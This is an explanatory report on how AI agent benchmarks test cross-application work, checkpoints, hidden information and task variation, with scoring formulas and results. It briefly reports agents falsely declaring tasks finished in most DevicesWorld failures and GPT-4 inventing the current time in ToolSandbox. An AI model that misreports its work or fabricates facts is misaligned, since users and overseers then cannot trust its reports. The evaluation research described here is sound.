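# What AI agent benchmarks test: work across applications, checkpoints, hidden information and varied tasks

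## How does an agent benchmark work, and what are the four properties?

An agent benchmark is a collection of computer tasks for testing AI agents. An agent here means an AI model, with the software around it, that takes a series of actions in an environment to finish a task. It might search a mailbox, fill in an expense claim or move a meeting. The benchmark supplies the task and the real or simulated software the agent works in. When the agent stops, a checker (a program, another model or sometimes a person) decides whether the run succeeded. The score is usually the share of successful runs.

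Older tests of language models mostly paired a question with an answer. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call a task "agentic" only if the model must interact repeatedly with an environment, gather information, and adapt its plan to what it finds. Fixing a reported bug in a large code repository meets this definition, but school arithmetic does not.

Scores on different agent benchmarks are hard to compare, even when the benchmarks are closely related. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a cleaned-up version of a 2024 desktop benchmark, but 20.6% of the tasks in the new benchmark. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one of the newer tasks, compared with roughly two minutes for one of the older ones. The newer tasks also differ in kind,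 since many draw on several applications or leave needed facts out of the instruction, and a few change while the agent is working.

Four properties of an agent benchmark are worth considering separately: whether tasks cross applications, whether the benchmark measures progress during a task (and reports it to the agent), whether the task depends on information the agent cannot see, and whether task details vary between runs.

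### One run from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the older of those two desktop benchmarks, describes the mechanics in full. Each of its 369 tasks has a configuration file. The benchmark's software reads this file, starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a saved snapshot, downloads the files the task needs and opens the right programs. Tasks often start partway through a piece of work, because that is when people tend to want help.

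The agent then receives an instruction in ordinary English and a first observation, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen), or both. It responds with a line of code for an action, such as clicking at given coordinates or pressing certain keys. The virtual machine carries out the action and sends back a new observation. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their experiments, while the main results in *OSWorld 2.0* come from runs of up to 500.

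After the agent finishes, the software saves any open files, extracts the relevant data and runs a checking script written for that task. If the instruction was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie store. The agent's claim to have done the task doesn't count as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some checkers also read the trajectory, which is the full record of the run's observations, actions and results.

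The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It connects the model to its tools, shows it observations and sets its step limits. A score depends on both the model and the harness. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 13.9% of tasks when it could send one tool call per step and 18.2% when it could send several. That is a difference of only four or five tasks out of 108, so its exact size is unreliable.

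### Calling functions and clicking on screens

Some agents work by calling functions instead of looking at a screen. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in customer service for a shop and an airline. The functions are typed, meaning that each is a named command with fixed fields to fill in. To return an order, for example, the agent supplies an order number, a list of items and a payment method. It gets back text, which may be data or an error such as "payment not found". The agent can't see the order database directly.

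An agent that reads screenshots must also locate buttons in the image. In 2024 this was a large part of the difficulty, and Xie and colleagues found that models often could not give precise coordinates. A failure might therefore mean that the agent had misunderstood the task, or just that it had missed the button. By mid-2026, *OSWorld 2.0* no longer treated basic screen control as the main problem. Its agents lost track of constraints, overlooked information that arrived late and guessed when they should have asked. This makes the design of the task, rather than the interface, more important than it used to be.

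The interfaces overlap. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has agents tap and swipe on an emulated phone but also offers a function for sending a text message. *MyPCBench* (2026), a desktop benchmark built around one person's computer, gives every model a command line as well as the mouse. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents observe the computer through screenshots, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files.

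### The main families

Widely used benchmarks fall roughly into five families, most of which appear in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026).

- Tool-calling benchmarks, such as τ-bench, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and MCP Atlas, test whether an agent picks the right functions and fills them in correctly.
- Browser benchmarks put the agent on working websites, as WebArena does with copies of everyday sites and WorkArena with enterprise software.
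- Desktop benchmarks, including OSWorld, its successor and *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), hand over a whole operating system.
- Phone benchmarks do the same for a mobile device: AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, while Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, simulate twelve phone-style apps that the agent reaches through function calls.
- Simulated workplaces add an employer, and Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built an imaginary software firm with internal websites and with colleagues, played by language models, whom the agent can message.

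### The formal model

Many of the papers behind these benchmarks describe a run as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of choosing actions with incomplete information. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the next action, and not on how things got there. In its usual form the model has five parts:

- S, the possible states. A state is everything true of the environment at one moment, including every email and calendar entry that the agent has not opened.
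- O, the possible observations, such as screenshots or the text that a function returns.
- A, the actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state.
- R, the reward function, which turns the run into a number, usually between 0 and 1.

At step t the environment is in state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t, and the environment moves to s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t). *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of desktop agents that have made a mistake, splits the state into two parts, s_t = (h_t, o_t), where h_t is whatever the agent does not currently see. Because the current screen shows only part of the state, the agent has to choose its action from the whole history, o_0, a_0, ..., o_t.

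T can involve chance. In τ-bench, the database always responds to a given function call in the same way, but a language model plays the customer, so the same question can get a different reply in another run.

Each of the four properties fits into this model. In cross-application work, the state covers more than one application. With a mailbox and a calendar, it has one part for each. The right action in one application must also depend on information or results from another, so tidying the mailbox and then separately tidying the calendar is not a cross-application task.

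Checkpoints, which concern R, are intermediate conditions that the checker tests separately from the final result. Many benchmarks have none. For example, *OS-MAP* (2025), another desktop benchmark, gives a single reward of 0 or 1 after the agent stops, and *Windows Agent Arena* leaves intermediate rewards to future work. Others compute a finer reward that the agent never sees. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task, but the checker applies them to the final state, when the agent can no longer fix anything. The agent gets checkpoint feedback only if the result of a check appears in some o_t during the run.

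Hidden information is the gap between s_t and o_t. Much of what the agent cannot see is irrelevant, so hidden state here means only the part of h_t that matters to the task. It need not be in a computer file. In τ-bench, for example, the state includes the customer's wishes, which the agent learns by talking to the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the simulated customer a phone that the agent can neither see nor operate, so the agent has to ask the customer to check whether airplane mode is on.

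The last element is the starting state, s_0. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a starting state plus an instruction. Many benchmarks hold both fixed, whereas dynamic configuration means drawing them from a range of possibilities. In AndroidWorld, a random seed picks the parameters that set the phone's starting state and the condition for success. Setting the success condition is the laborious part, as Rawles and colleagues point out. If a meeting's title changes and the checker still looks for the old title, a correct run fails.

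### Three levels for each property

A yes or no for each property would hide too much, so the comparison in later sections uses three levels.

| Property | Absent | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-application tasks | One application is enough for each task | Tasks use several applications but carry nothing between them, or only a minority do | Most tasks need information or results from one application in another |
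| Checkpoints | The checker gives one verdict on the end result | The checker scores checkpoints, but the agent does not hear the results | The agent gets checkpoint feedback while it can still act on it |
| Hidden information | The instruction and first observation contain every fact the task needs | The agent must look facts up, and they stay put until it does | The agent must ask someone for a fact, or catch a change during the run |
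| Dynamic configuration | Every run of a task has the same instruction, data and starting state | A task has a fixed set of variants, prepared in advance | Each run draws new values, and both the starting state and the check follow them |

In this report, an application is anything with its own data and interface. A website counts as one application, and so does a single database accessed through a dozen functions. If only a minority of a benchmark's tasks reach a level, the benchmark is rated one level lower. If the developers don't publish the share of tasks that reach a level, the rating is based on their description of the tasks.

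*OSWorld 2.0* gets "partial" on hidden information because only 10 of its 108 tasks change during the run, and the agent should consult the user in only 6. Setting the cutoff for "full" at half the tasks is arbitrary, but without a cutoff, those few tasks would be enough for "full".

The rule for hidden information may look strict, but it is needed because nearly every cross-application task involves some hidden state. A screenshot of a mailbox, for example, does not show the calendar. An agent can find such information by searching thoroughly, which can be hard work, but searching will not help if the agent doesn't know there is a question to ask, or if it read an email ten minutes before a correction arrived.

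The label "full" also does not indicate quality. Checkpoint feedback, for example, may well make a task easier, and few real jobs come with a checker that reports each omission.

### Between runs and during a run

Researchers use the word "dynamic" in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. Rawles and colleagues mean that task parameters change from one run to the next. Froger and colleagues mean that the environment changes on its own during a run. For example, a friend suggests another time, and time passes while the model is thinking. Yehudai and colleagues call an environment dynamic if the agent's actions change it, unlike a set of saved web pages. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers another case, in which the tools change from version to version.

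Dynamic configuration here means only variation between runs, which is set before the agent's first action and affects s_0 in the formal model. A mid-run change happens in the environment while the agent works, without the agent causing it, and affects T.

There is a simple way to tell them apart. Start the same task twice and compare the starting states; if they differ, the configuration is dynamic. Then leave the agent idle and watch. If facts that matter to the task change anyway, the benchmark has mid-run changes. (The second test can miss an event that waits for the agent to do something first, such as a friend's answer to a message.)

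The table lists mid-run changes under hidden information because a change such as a new email stays hidden until the agent opens the mailbox or receives a notification. Froger and colleagues make these notifications configurable, with a policy that sets which events trigger one. A pop-up that shifts between the screenshot and the click does not count as a mid-run change, because it changes the screen but not the task. *OSWorld 2.0* puts such cases in a separate category.

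Yao and colleagues run each task several times with the same database and the same instructions for the customer, so only the models' sampled wording varies. They use these runs to estimate pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. Repeating a task this way cannot show what would happen with a different order or customer.

### An invented example: moving a meeting

Suppose an agent manages someone's calendar. In the simplest version of the task, the calendar is already open to Thursday, and the agent is told to move the 14:00 meeting with Dana to 16:30. The checker looks for the meeting at 16:30. This task has none of the four properties and tests only whether the agent can operate a calendar.

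The task becomes a cross-application task if the instruction is changed to "My Thursday flight has changed. Move the meeting with Dana to the first free hour that starts at least an hour after I land." The new landing time, 15:30, is in an email from the airline. The answer is still 16:30, but the agent has to find a time in one application and use it in another. If it uses the old landing time from the calendar, the run fails even if every click is accurate.

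Checkpoints change what a developer can learn from the score without changing the task. Suppose the checker gives one point for opening the airline's email, one for a calendar entry at the right time and one for an updated invitation to Dana. An agent that misses only the invitation gets a partial score of two thirds. Under strict completion, which counts a run only when it meets every required condition, the agent gets zero. If the environment alerts the agent before it stops that Dana has no new invitation, the agent can fix the omission, but the task no longer tests whether it would have noticed unprompted.

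The task can test hidden information if the instruction also says "at a time that suits Dana" and the agent cannot see her calendar. The simulated user, a model playing the person the agent works for, is told that Dana leaves at 17:00 on Thursdays and is free at 9:00 on Friday, and will mention this if the agent asks. An hour's meeting at 16:30 on Thursday is now wrong because it would run past the time Dana leaves, but the agent cannot learn this from the mailbox.

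During the run, after the agent has read the first email, the airline sends a second one saying that the passenger has a seat on an earlier plane and will land at 13:30. The meeting can now start at 14:30 on Thursday, which suits Dana. An agent that never checks the mailbox again will pick Friday, based on information that was correct when it read the first email.

Dynamic configuration turns the task into a template with blanks for the names, flight times and existing appointments. Each run fills the blanks with new values to produce a new instance. The answer may be Thursday at 14:30 in one instance and Friday morning in another. In a third, the new flight lands early enough that the meeting should stay where it is, so an agent that always moves the meeting gets it wrong. The checker has to compute the right slot from the values drawn, which takes more programming than a comparison with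 14:30, but having seen the old answer no longer helps an agent.

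## Which benchmarks require work across several applications?

The number of applications in a benchmark's environment, which developers often report, is a poor guide to whether any one task requires work across several of them. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for the models that judge agents' runs, covers 112 desktop applications, but the average task uses 1.98 of them, and 83.2% of tasks use exactly two. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has ten applications and 201 tasks. The task counts for each application, such as 25 for Visual Studio Code and 8 for qBittorrent, add up to exactly 201, so each task belongs to a single application. An agent could apparently get a perfect score without carrying anything from one application to another.

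### Available, opened or needed

One can count the applications available in the environment, those an agent opens during a run, or those whose contents the agent needs in another application. The first two counts can be high even if no task requires work across applications.

The number of applications opened also depends on the agent. Based on the instruction and setup alone, 64.8% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* need two or more applications or services. Counting the applications that agents used in their runs raises the share to 75.9%, because agents sometimes chose to use additional applications. An agent can also use a single terminal for work that a person would do in three programs.

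A task may need two applications without passing information between them, as with tidying a mailbox and then a calendar. One test for a link is whether changing the data in one application changes the correct result in the other. In the example of the meeting with Dana, a new landing time in the airline's email changes the correct calendar entry, so the mailbox and the calendar are linked.

Averages can also mislead, because they don't show what share of tasks use more than one application and so could require work across them. A mean of 1.8 applications per task could mean that four fifths of the tasks use two applications and the rest use one, or that two fifths use three and the rest use one.

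### OSWorld and its Verified version

Xie and colleagues classify 101 of OSWorld's 369 Ubuntu Linux tasks (27.4%) as multi-application and the rest as single-application. Its tasks use an average of 1.35 applications according to *OSWorld 2.0* and 1.34 according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), both successors to OSWorld. OSWorld therefore gets only a "partial" rating for cross-application tasks.

The share is probably low partly because multi-application tasks take longer to create. Xie and colleagues found many single-application tasks in forums and tutorials, but few that combined programs, so they had to invent most of those themselves. They spent about 750 hours on the 101 multi-application tasks and 650 hours on the 268 others, or roughly 7.4 hours per task compared with 2.4.

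OSWorld's scripts check the final state, so on a task that spans several applications they usually check the place where the information should end up. For example, if the task is to copy figures into a spreadsheet, the run passes when the spreadsheet contains the right figures, even if the agent never opened the program that was supposed to supply them.

In July 2025 the developers, XLANG Lab, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. Some of the original setups sent key presses to a word processor before it had loaded, and some instructions were vague, for instance about which shade of green counted as a green background. The project page by Xie and colleagues also lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, for a 361-task version. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that the team had changed about another tenth of the instructions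 since the July release. Scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore don't come from exactly the same test.

Still, agents have improved greatly. The best agent in the original paper completed 12.24% of tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of August 7, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, both without a separate way to run code. The top entry, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, had a separate way to run code and reached 90.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

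In the 2024 results, GPT-4, reading a text listing of the screen, completed 3.0% of the multi-application tasks and 15.7% of the single-application tasks, the second figure being calculated from its other results. Human testers completed 73.3% of the multi-application tasks and about 72.0% of the single-application ones, so the multi-application tasks were no harder for people. But GPT-4V, working from screenshots alone, did slightly better on multi-application tasks (6.0%, against about 5.0%). The number of applications may make little difference to an agent that struggles to click the right button.

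The 2026 leaderboard gives only overall rates. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so it failed about 50 tasks. It could have completed anywhere from nearly half of the multi-application tasks, if all its failures were in that group, to all of them, if none were. The gap seen in 2024 may therefore have closed, or multi-application tasks may account for most of the remaining failures.

### AppWorld

In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code instead of using a screen. The code calls functions in simulated versions of everyday services. *ProST* (2025), a study of agents built from small language models, lists nine of these services: Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. AppWorld also has two helper applications. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that agents should keep improving after deployment, counts 457 functions in total. The databases describe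 about 100 fictional people, who have relatives, roommates and a history of messages and payments.

The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, each with several variants. The average task involves 1.8 applications and 9.5 different functions, and the most demanding tasks use 26 functions. The output of one function call is often the input to a later one. For example, an agent might have to look up a shared expense in Splitwise, work out what one roommate owes, and request that amount through Venmo. If the agent misreads the expense, it will request the wrong amount even though the Venmo call succeeds.

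One call can depend on another within the same application. An agent that fetches a contact list and then texts someone on it may use only the phone application. The average of 1.8 does not show how common this is, for the reason given above. AppWorld rates "full" here because *Position* describes its tasks as requiring agents to move between several applications, but the rating would be more secure with a published share of such tasks.

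AppWorld's checker runs hand-written assertions on the final state of the database, and a run succeeds only if all of them hold. Some assertions check that the required changes happened, and others check for unintended changes, such as a payment request to the wrong roommate. Checking for unintended changes is especially useful when agents write code, since one badly written loop can send a request to everyone in the house.

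*ProST* cites a success rate of 48.8% for GPT-4o on AppWorld's ordinary test set, where its best team of small models reached 46.4%. These models are too old to show what current ones can do. AppWorld also has a harder test set, whose tasks need applications absent from the training tasks.

### Websites, office software and several devices

WebArena tests agents on copies of everyday websites. Xie and colleagues list it as having 812 tasks made from 241 templates. Their comparison table marks it as having no cross-application tasks, presumably because everything happens in one browser. This report counts each website as an application and rates WebArena "partial" because a small minority of its tasks span several sites, for instance when the agent has to find something on one and record it on another.

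Office work more naturally involves handovers between applications, and *OfficeBench* (2024) was one of the first benchmarks to use it. The benchmark simulates office applications and has the agent switch between them explicitly. *OfficeBench* reports that this switching helped agents manage several applications, but that the models of the time still struggled with workflows that crossed them.

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work in real Windows software. Its 181 tasks use 17 applications, and 77.9% of the tasks involve at least two. A language model wrote tasks based on the daily routines of 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer. People removed the unclear tasks, and another model generated the documents and spreadsheets. Tasks often combine Excel with the email program Thunderbird, because people often email figures from a spreadsheet.

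Tasks use an average of 2.4 applications, but this includes File Explorer, the Windows program for finding files, which appears in 59 tasks. Without it, the average would be about 2.1. Some agents may need File Explorer only to open a document, which hardly counts as a handover. The developers' description still supports a "full" rating, since they designed most tasks around moving information between programs.

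The best result was 20.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots and a text listing of the screen. It completed 35.9% of single-application tasks, 17.5% of tasks that move through several applications in sequence, and 14.0% of tasks that also require a conditional decision.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score on WindowsWorld is little evidence of how well it handles handovers between applications, because it also failed almost all the single-application tasks. It completed at most 0.55% of WindowsWorld tasks overall, but Yutori's leaderboard has it at 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified. It seems unlikely that Windows is that much harder than Linux. Li and colleagues say that the model failed to locate items on the screen, and the harness may well have been a poor fit for it.

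*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) spreads tasks over phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. Its 6,140 tasks each involve up to four devices. In one task, the agent reads a verification code on one phone, finds a contact on another, and submits both through a form in a desktop browser. The agent can learn the smart home's state only by querying it.

DevicesWorld is unusually explicit about how it makes a task depend on several devices. Each task design specifies where the information is visible, what the agent must work out from it, and which outputs should result. A review step then checks whether every listed device takes part. The developers also check that the setup does not already contain the answer and that the checker rejects missing or incorrect results. Many benchmarks would benefit from something like the device check, because a model asked to write a "multi-application"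 task can easily produce two unrelated chores.

Five agents tried a fixed selection of DevicesWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Their success rates ranged from 9.5% to 12.5%. UFO³, which splits a task into parts and gives each device its own agent, scored highest. GPT-5.5, the model used in UFO³, reached 12.0% without this structure. No agent completed any task that combined a phone, a desktop and the smart home.

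AutomationBench, Toolathlon and APEX-Agents all require work across several applications. AutomationBench tests business workflows, Toolathlon has agents call functions in a wide range of everyday and professional software, and APEX-Agents sets assignments from banking, consulting and law. Newer models have done better on AutomationBench. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%.

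| Benchmark | Applications available | Tasks | Use of several applications | Cross-application level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 8 main ones, plus system tools | 369 | 27.4% of tasks; 1.35 applications on average | Partial |
| AppWorld | 9, plus 2 helpers | 750 | 1.8 applications on average | Full, going by the description |
| WebArena | 6 websites | 812 | A small minority of tasks | Partial |
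| WindowsWorld | 17 | 181 | 77.9% of tasks; 2.4 applications on average | Full |
| DevicesWorld | Many, on three types of device | 6,140 | All tasks use several devices | Full |
| MCPWorld | 10 | 201 | Each task belongs to one application | Absent |

### Is the handover hard, or are the tasks just longer?

Tasks that cross applications tend to be longer, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so a lower score on them does not show that the handover between applications is the problem. *T1-Bench* (2026) tests agents in conversations about services such as hotels and cruises. Success falls steadily as a conversation covers more of these domains, but the amount of text that the models process also rises, to more than 1.7 million tokens (word fragments) in conversations covering 8 to 11 domains. Either the number of domains or the amount of text could explain the decline.

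OSWorld's 2024 results have the same weakness. Multi-application tasks took more steps than most others, but all tasks had the same 15-step limit. Human scores were steady, which suggests that the tasks were not simply unclear or unfair, but people had no such limit.

WindowsWorld gives the most direct evidence that tasks are harder for agents when they span several applications. Li and colleagues compared single-application and multi-application tasks of about the same length, measured by the fewest actions an expert would need. Agents succeeded on 46.15% of the single-application tasks, which averaged 10.92 actions, and 14.29% of the multi-application tasks, which averaged 11.26.

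This is far from what length alone would predict. If every action succeeds independently with the same probability p, a task of n actions succeeds with probability p^n. A success rate of 46.15% over 10.92 actions gives a p of about 0.93, which predicts a rate of about 45% over 11.26 actions. The actual rate was less than a third of that. The agents even had a higher step limit on the multi-application tasks, 25 instead of 15.

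This is decent evidence that something besides length matters, but it doesn't show that the handover does. The comparison is also small, because WindowsWorld has only 39 single-application tasks, and 46.15% of a subset of them must mean 6 out of 13 or 12 out of 26. The two groups of tasks probably also differ in which programs they use. If Thunderbird is hard for agents to use, they will do badly on tasks that include it even when nothing has to move between programs. A better control would use single-application tasks in the same software.

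Where runs failed is another reason for doubt. On multi-application tasks, 39.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs and 23.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed at the first checkpoint. An early checkpoint can be as simple as having the right file open, so many of these runs probably failed before there was anything to transfer between applications. But when Li and colleagues read individual runs, they also found failures in the transfer itself, as well as trouble opening files with Chinese names.

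DevicesWorld reports that in 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't. In 25.7% of those runs, or about 15% of all failures, the agent had worked on all the relevant devices but left requirements unmet on at least two of them. Confusion over which device or location should receive a result accounted for at most 11.0% of any agent's false declarations of success. These two categories are the most closely tied to having several devices, and together they cover roughly 15% to 21% of failed runs.

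More often, the agent produced the right kind of output on the right device but got the contents wrong, for example by leaving out a field. Among runs that used up their budget, the most common problem was failing to get information from the source device. One agent read the policy and the spreadsheet on the desktop but could not find the right time in the phone's calendar, so it never began the update. The failure occurred only on the phone, but it also stopped work on the desktop. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating every failure as a coordination failure.

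Some failures happen when one agent hands over to another. In UFO³, a planning model summarizes what one device's agent has found and passes the summary to the next, which can lose exact values and field names. A single agent with the whole history avoids this problem, but in a long run it may mistake the device it used most recently for the one that should receive the result.

Working across several applications may now lower scores less for stronger models. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* average 3.45 applications and 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on them, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, whose tasks use fewer than half as many applications on average. This 7.7-point drop is much smaller than the drop in WindowsWorld. The OSWorld and *OSWorld-Pro* scores may not be strictly comparable, since *OSWorld-Pro* also evaluates the process. Also, a subgoal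 that depends on an earlier one may be in the same application.

A cleaner experiment would give agents the same chain of subtasks in two versions. The instruction would supply every value the later subtasks need in one version, while in the other the agent would have to take those values from the previous application. Because the programs and most of the steps would be the same, a difference in success would be much better evidence of how well agents carry information between applications. *OSWorld-Pro* mentions a benchmark called ChainWorld that could be a starting point, since it already strings loosely connected OSWorld tasks together.

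### Agents that avoid the interface

An agent that can write code often doesn't need to open the applications a task's designers intended it to use. By Epoch AI's count, about 15% of OSWorld tasks require only typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. For example, an agent can edit spreadsheet files directly with widely used Python packages.

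Epoch AI describes a task that asks for contact details from a set of documents, organized in a spreadsheet. A person would open each document, copy the details and paste them into the spreadsheet program. Claude Sonnet 4 instead downloaded two Python packages for handling tables, even though its harness included no tool for running code. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal, so a leaderboard entry marked as having no coding channel may still include work done by script.

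Using a script changes the handover little, because the script still has to find the right contact details in the documents and put them in the right columns. If the documents change, the correct spreadsheet changes, so the task still passes the test for dependence between applications. The script does avoid the practical work of using two interfaces, such as finding the right menu, dealing with a dialog box and remembering which window is which. A score earned this way is therefore good evidence about an agent that will have a terminal in its job, but much weaker evidence about one that must work through a company's old claims portal, which may offer no other way in.

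WindowsWorld restricts agents to the graphical interface, but its 17 applications include PowerShell and Windows Terminal, so agents can still reach a command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets agents use shell commands as well as the mouse on OSWorld 2.0, whose main official baselines mostly use the graphical interface alone. A gain over those baselines could come from better planning or from access to the shell.

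MCPWorld lets researchers vary whether an agent works through the screen, through functions that the application exposes, or through both. The functions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. Yan and colleagues chose open-source applications so that they could insert checks into the programs. If the task is to pause a piece of code at a certain line, the checker receives a signal from inside the code editor when the pause happens, whether the agent clicked a button or called a function. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 75.12% of the tasks. Each MCPWorld task stays within one program, but researchers could use the same method to compare these ways of working on tasks that span several applications.

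## Do benchmarks measure progress, and does the agent hear about it?

Under strict completion, an agent that never found the right file scores the same zero as one that did everything except send the final email. Checkpoints can tell these runs apart, but most of the best-known benchmarks have none. Xu and colleagues compared The Agent Company, their simulated workplace, with 18 other benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld, AppWorld and τ-bench. By their count, none of the 18 gave partial scores for intermediate checkpoints. (Their list omits AgentBoard and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks from 2024 that did.)

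### What researchers mean by "checkpoint"

Researchers usually use "checkpoints" to mean partial credit, which the checker calculates after the run ends. Some benchmarks also evaluate the order and quality of the agent's steps. Very few give the agent checkpoint feedback during the run. AgentBoard, for example, measures progress after every action but doesn't report it to the agent.

In software testing, "checkpoint" has a different meaning, a saved state that a tester can restore. In *StatePortal*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write files that put a program directly into a state that would otherwise take many actions to reach, such as a point deep inside a game. Agents working from screenshots completed 10.4% of trials when they began from such a saved state, and none when they began from the opening screen. Saved states, like OSWorld's virtual machine snapshots,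 are useful for setting up a task, but they don't measure progress.

### How partial credit works

AgentBoard was an early attempt to put agents' progress on a common scale. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, assembled 1,013 text-based problems, ranging from household chores to online shopping, and divided most kinds of problem into subgoals. For a problem with K subgoals, the progress rate at step t is

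r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

Here f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if the state at step i matches subgoal g_k and 0 if it doesn't. The checker calculates the share of subgoals matched at each step, and the progress rate is the highest share so far. For example, to put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For tasks where subgoals would be awkward, such as editing a spreadsheet, the checker measures how similar the current table is to the correct one.

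The progress rate never falls because its formula takes a maximum. An agent that moves a meeting to the right time and then moves it away again keeps its credit. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, uses the share of checks that pass in the current state, so a wrong change can lower the score. ProCredit's measure seems better for judging a result, while AgentBoard's is better for measuring the furthest an agent got.

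GPT-4, the best model in AgentBoard's 2024 results, had an average progress rate of 70.0% and a success rate of 47.9%. The progress rate was most informative for weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of only 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Ma and colleagues also rated progress by hand in 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic ones for every kind. The raters were the benchmark's own developers, although they didn't see the automatic scores. High agreement about progress also doesn't show that the progress is useful, since nobody gets reimbursed for a half-finished expense claim.

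The Agent Company gives each checkpoint a number of points and reserves half of the score for finishing:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

S_full is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one example, an agent has to close out a two-week block of work at the software firm. It moves the unfinished issues to the next block (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It downloads the code but fails to run a script on it (1 of 2), and never shares the report (0 of 2) or responds to the manager's comments (0 of 1). It earns 4 of the 8 points, and because the run is incomplete, its score is half that fraction, or 0.25. An agent that missed only one point would get 0.44, and a perfect run gets 1.

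Readers can easily mistake the blended score for the share of the work done. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, these figures imply that it earned about 48% of the points per task on average. Completed tasks account for 30.3 percentage points of this, so its failed runs earned only about 26% of their points on average, and most were not near misses.

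### Milestones, minefields and the order of events

Some tasks have steps that can happen in any order and others that can't. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, represent this with a graph of milestones, which are events that must happen during a run. ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls functions on something like a phone. In one, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

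1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls the function for sending a message with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains the right text, addressed to the right number.

The first two milestones can come in either order. The call to send the message must follow both, and the new database entry must follow the call. Lu and colleagues draw these requirements as arrows between milestones. The arrows never form a loop, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph.

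To score a run, the software saves a snapshot of the databases and the conversation after every turn. It then looks for the best way of pairing milestones with turns without breaking the required order:

score_M+ = max over f of (1/m) × Σ_i sim(v_i, s_f(i))

The pairing f assigns each of the m milestones v_i to a turn f(i), and sim measures from 0 to 1 how well the snapshot at that turn matches the milestone. The score is the average match under the best permitted pairing.

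The agent might try to send the message, get a connection error, turn on cellular service and try again. Only the second attempt can count as milestone 3, because milestone 1 has to happen first. The failed attempt doesn't lower the agent's score, which is reasonable because the error message was the agent's only way to discover the problem. Lu and colleagues record the number of turns separately.

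The similarity measure requires some details, such as a phone number, to match exactly, but gives partial credit for others, such as the wording of a message. The software combines these scores with a geometric mean. If the number is right (1) and the wording scores 0.64, the match is √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. If the other three milestones match perfectly, the run scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95. If the number is wrong, the geometric mean is zero, however good the wording.

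Minefields are events that must not happen. The final score is

score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

where score_M− is the match with the minefields, and I is 1 if that match is zero and 0 otherwise. Hitting a minefield wipes out the whole score. Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for tasks that are impossible because they have withheld a necessary function. In one such task, GPT-4 had no way to find out the current time, so it made one up and used it in a calculation. It scored zero.

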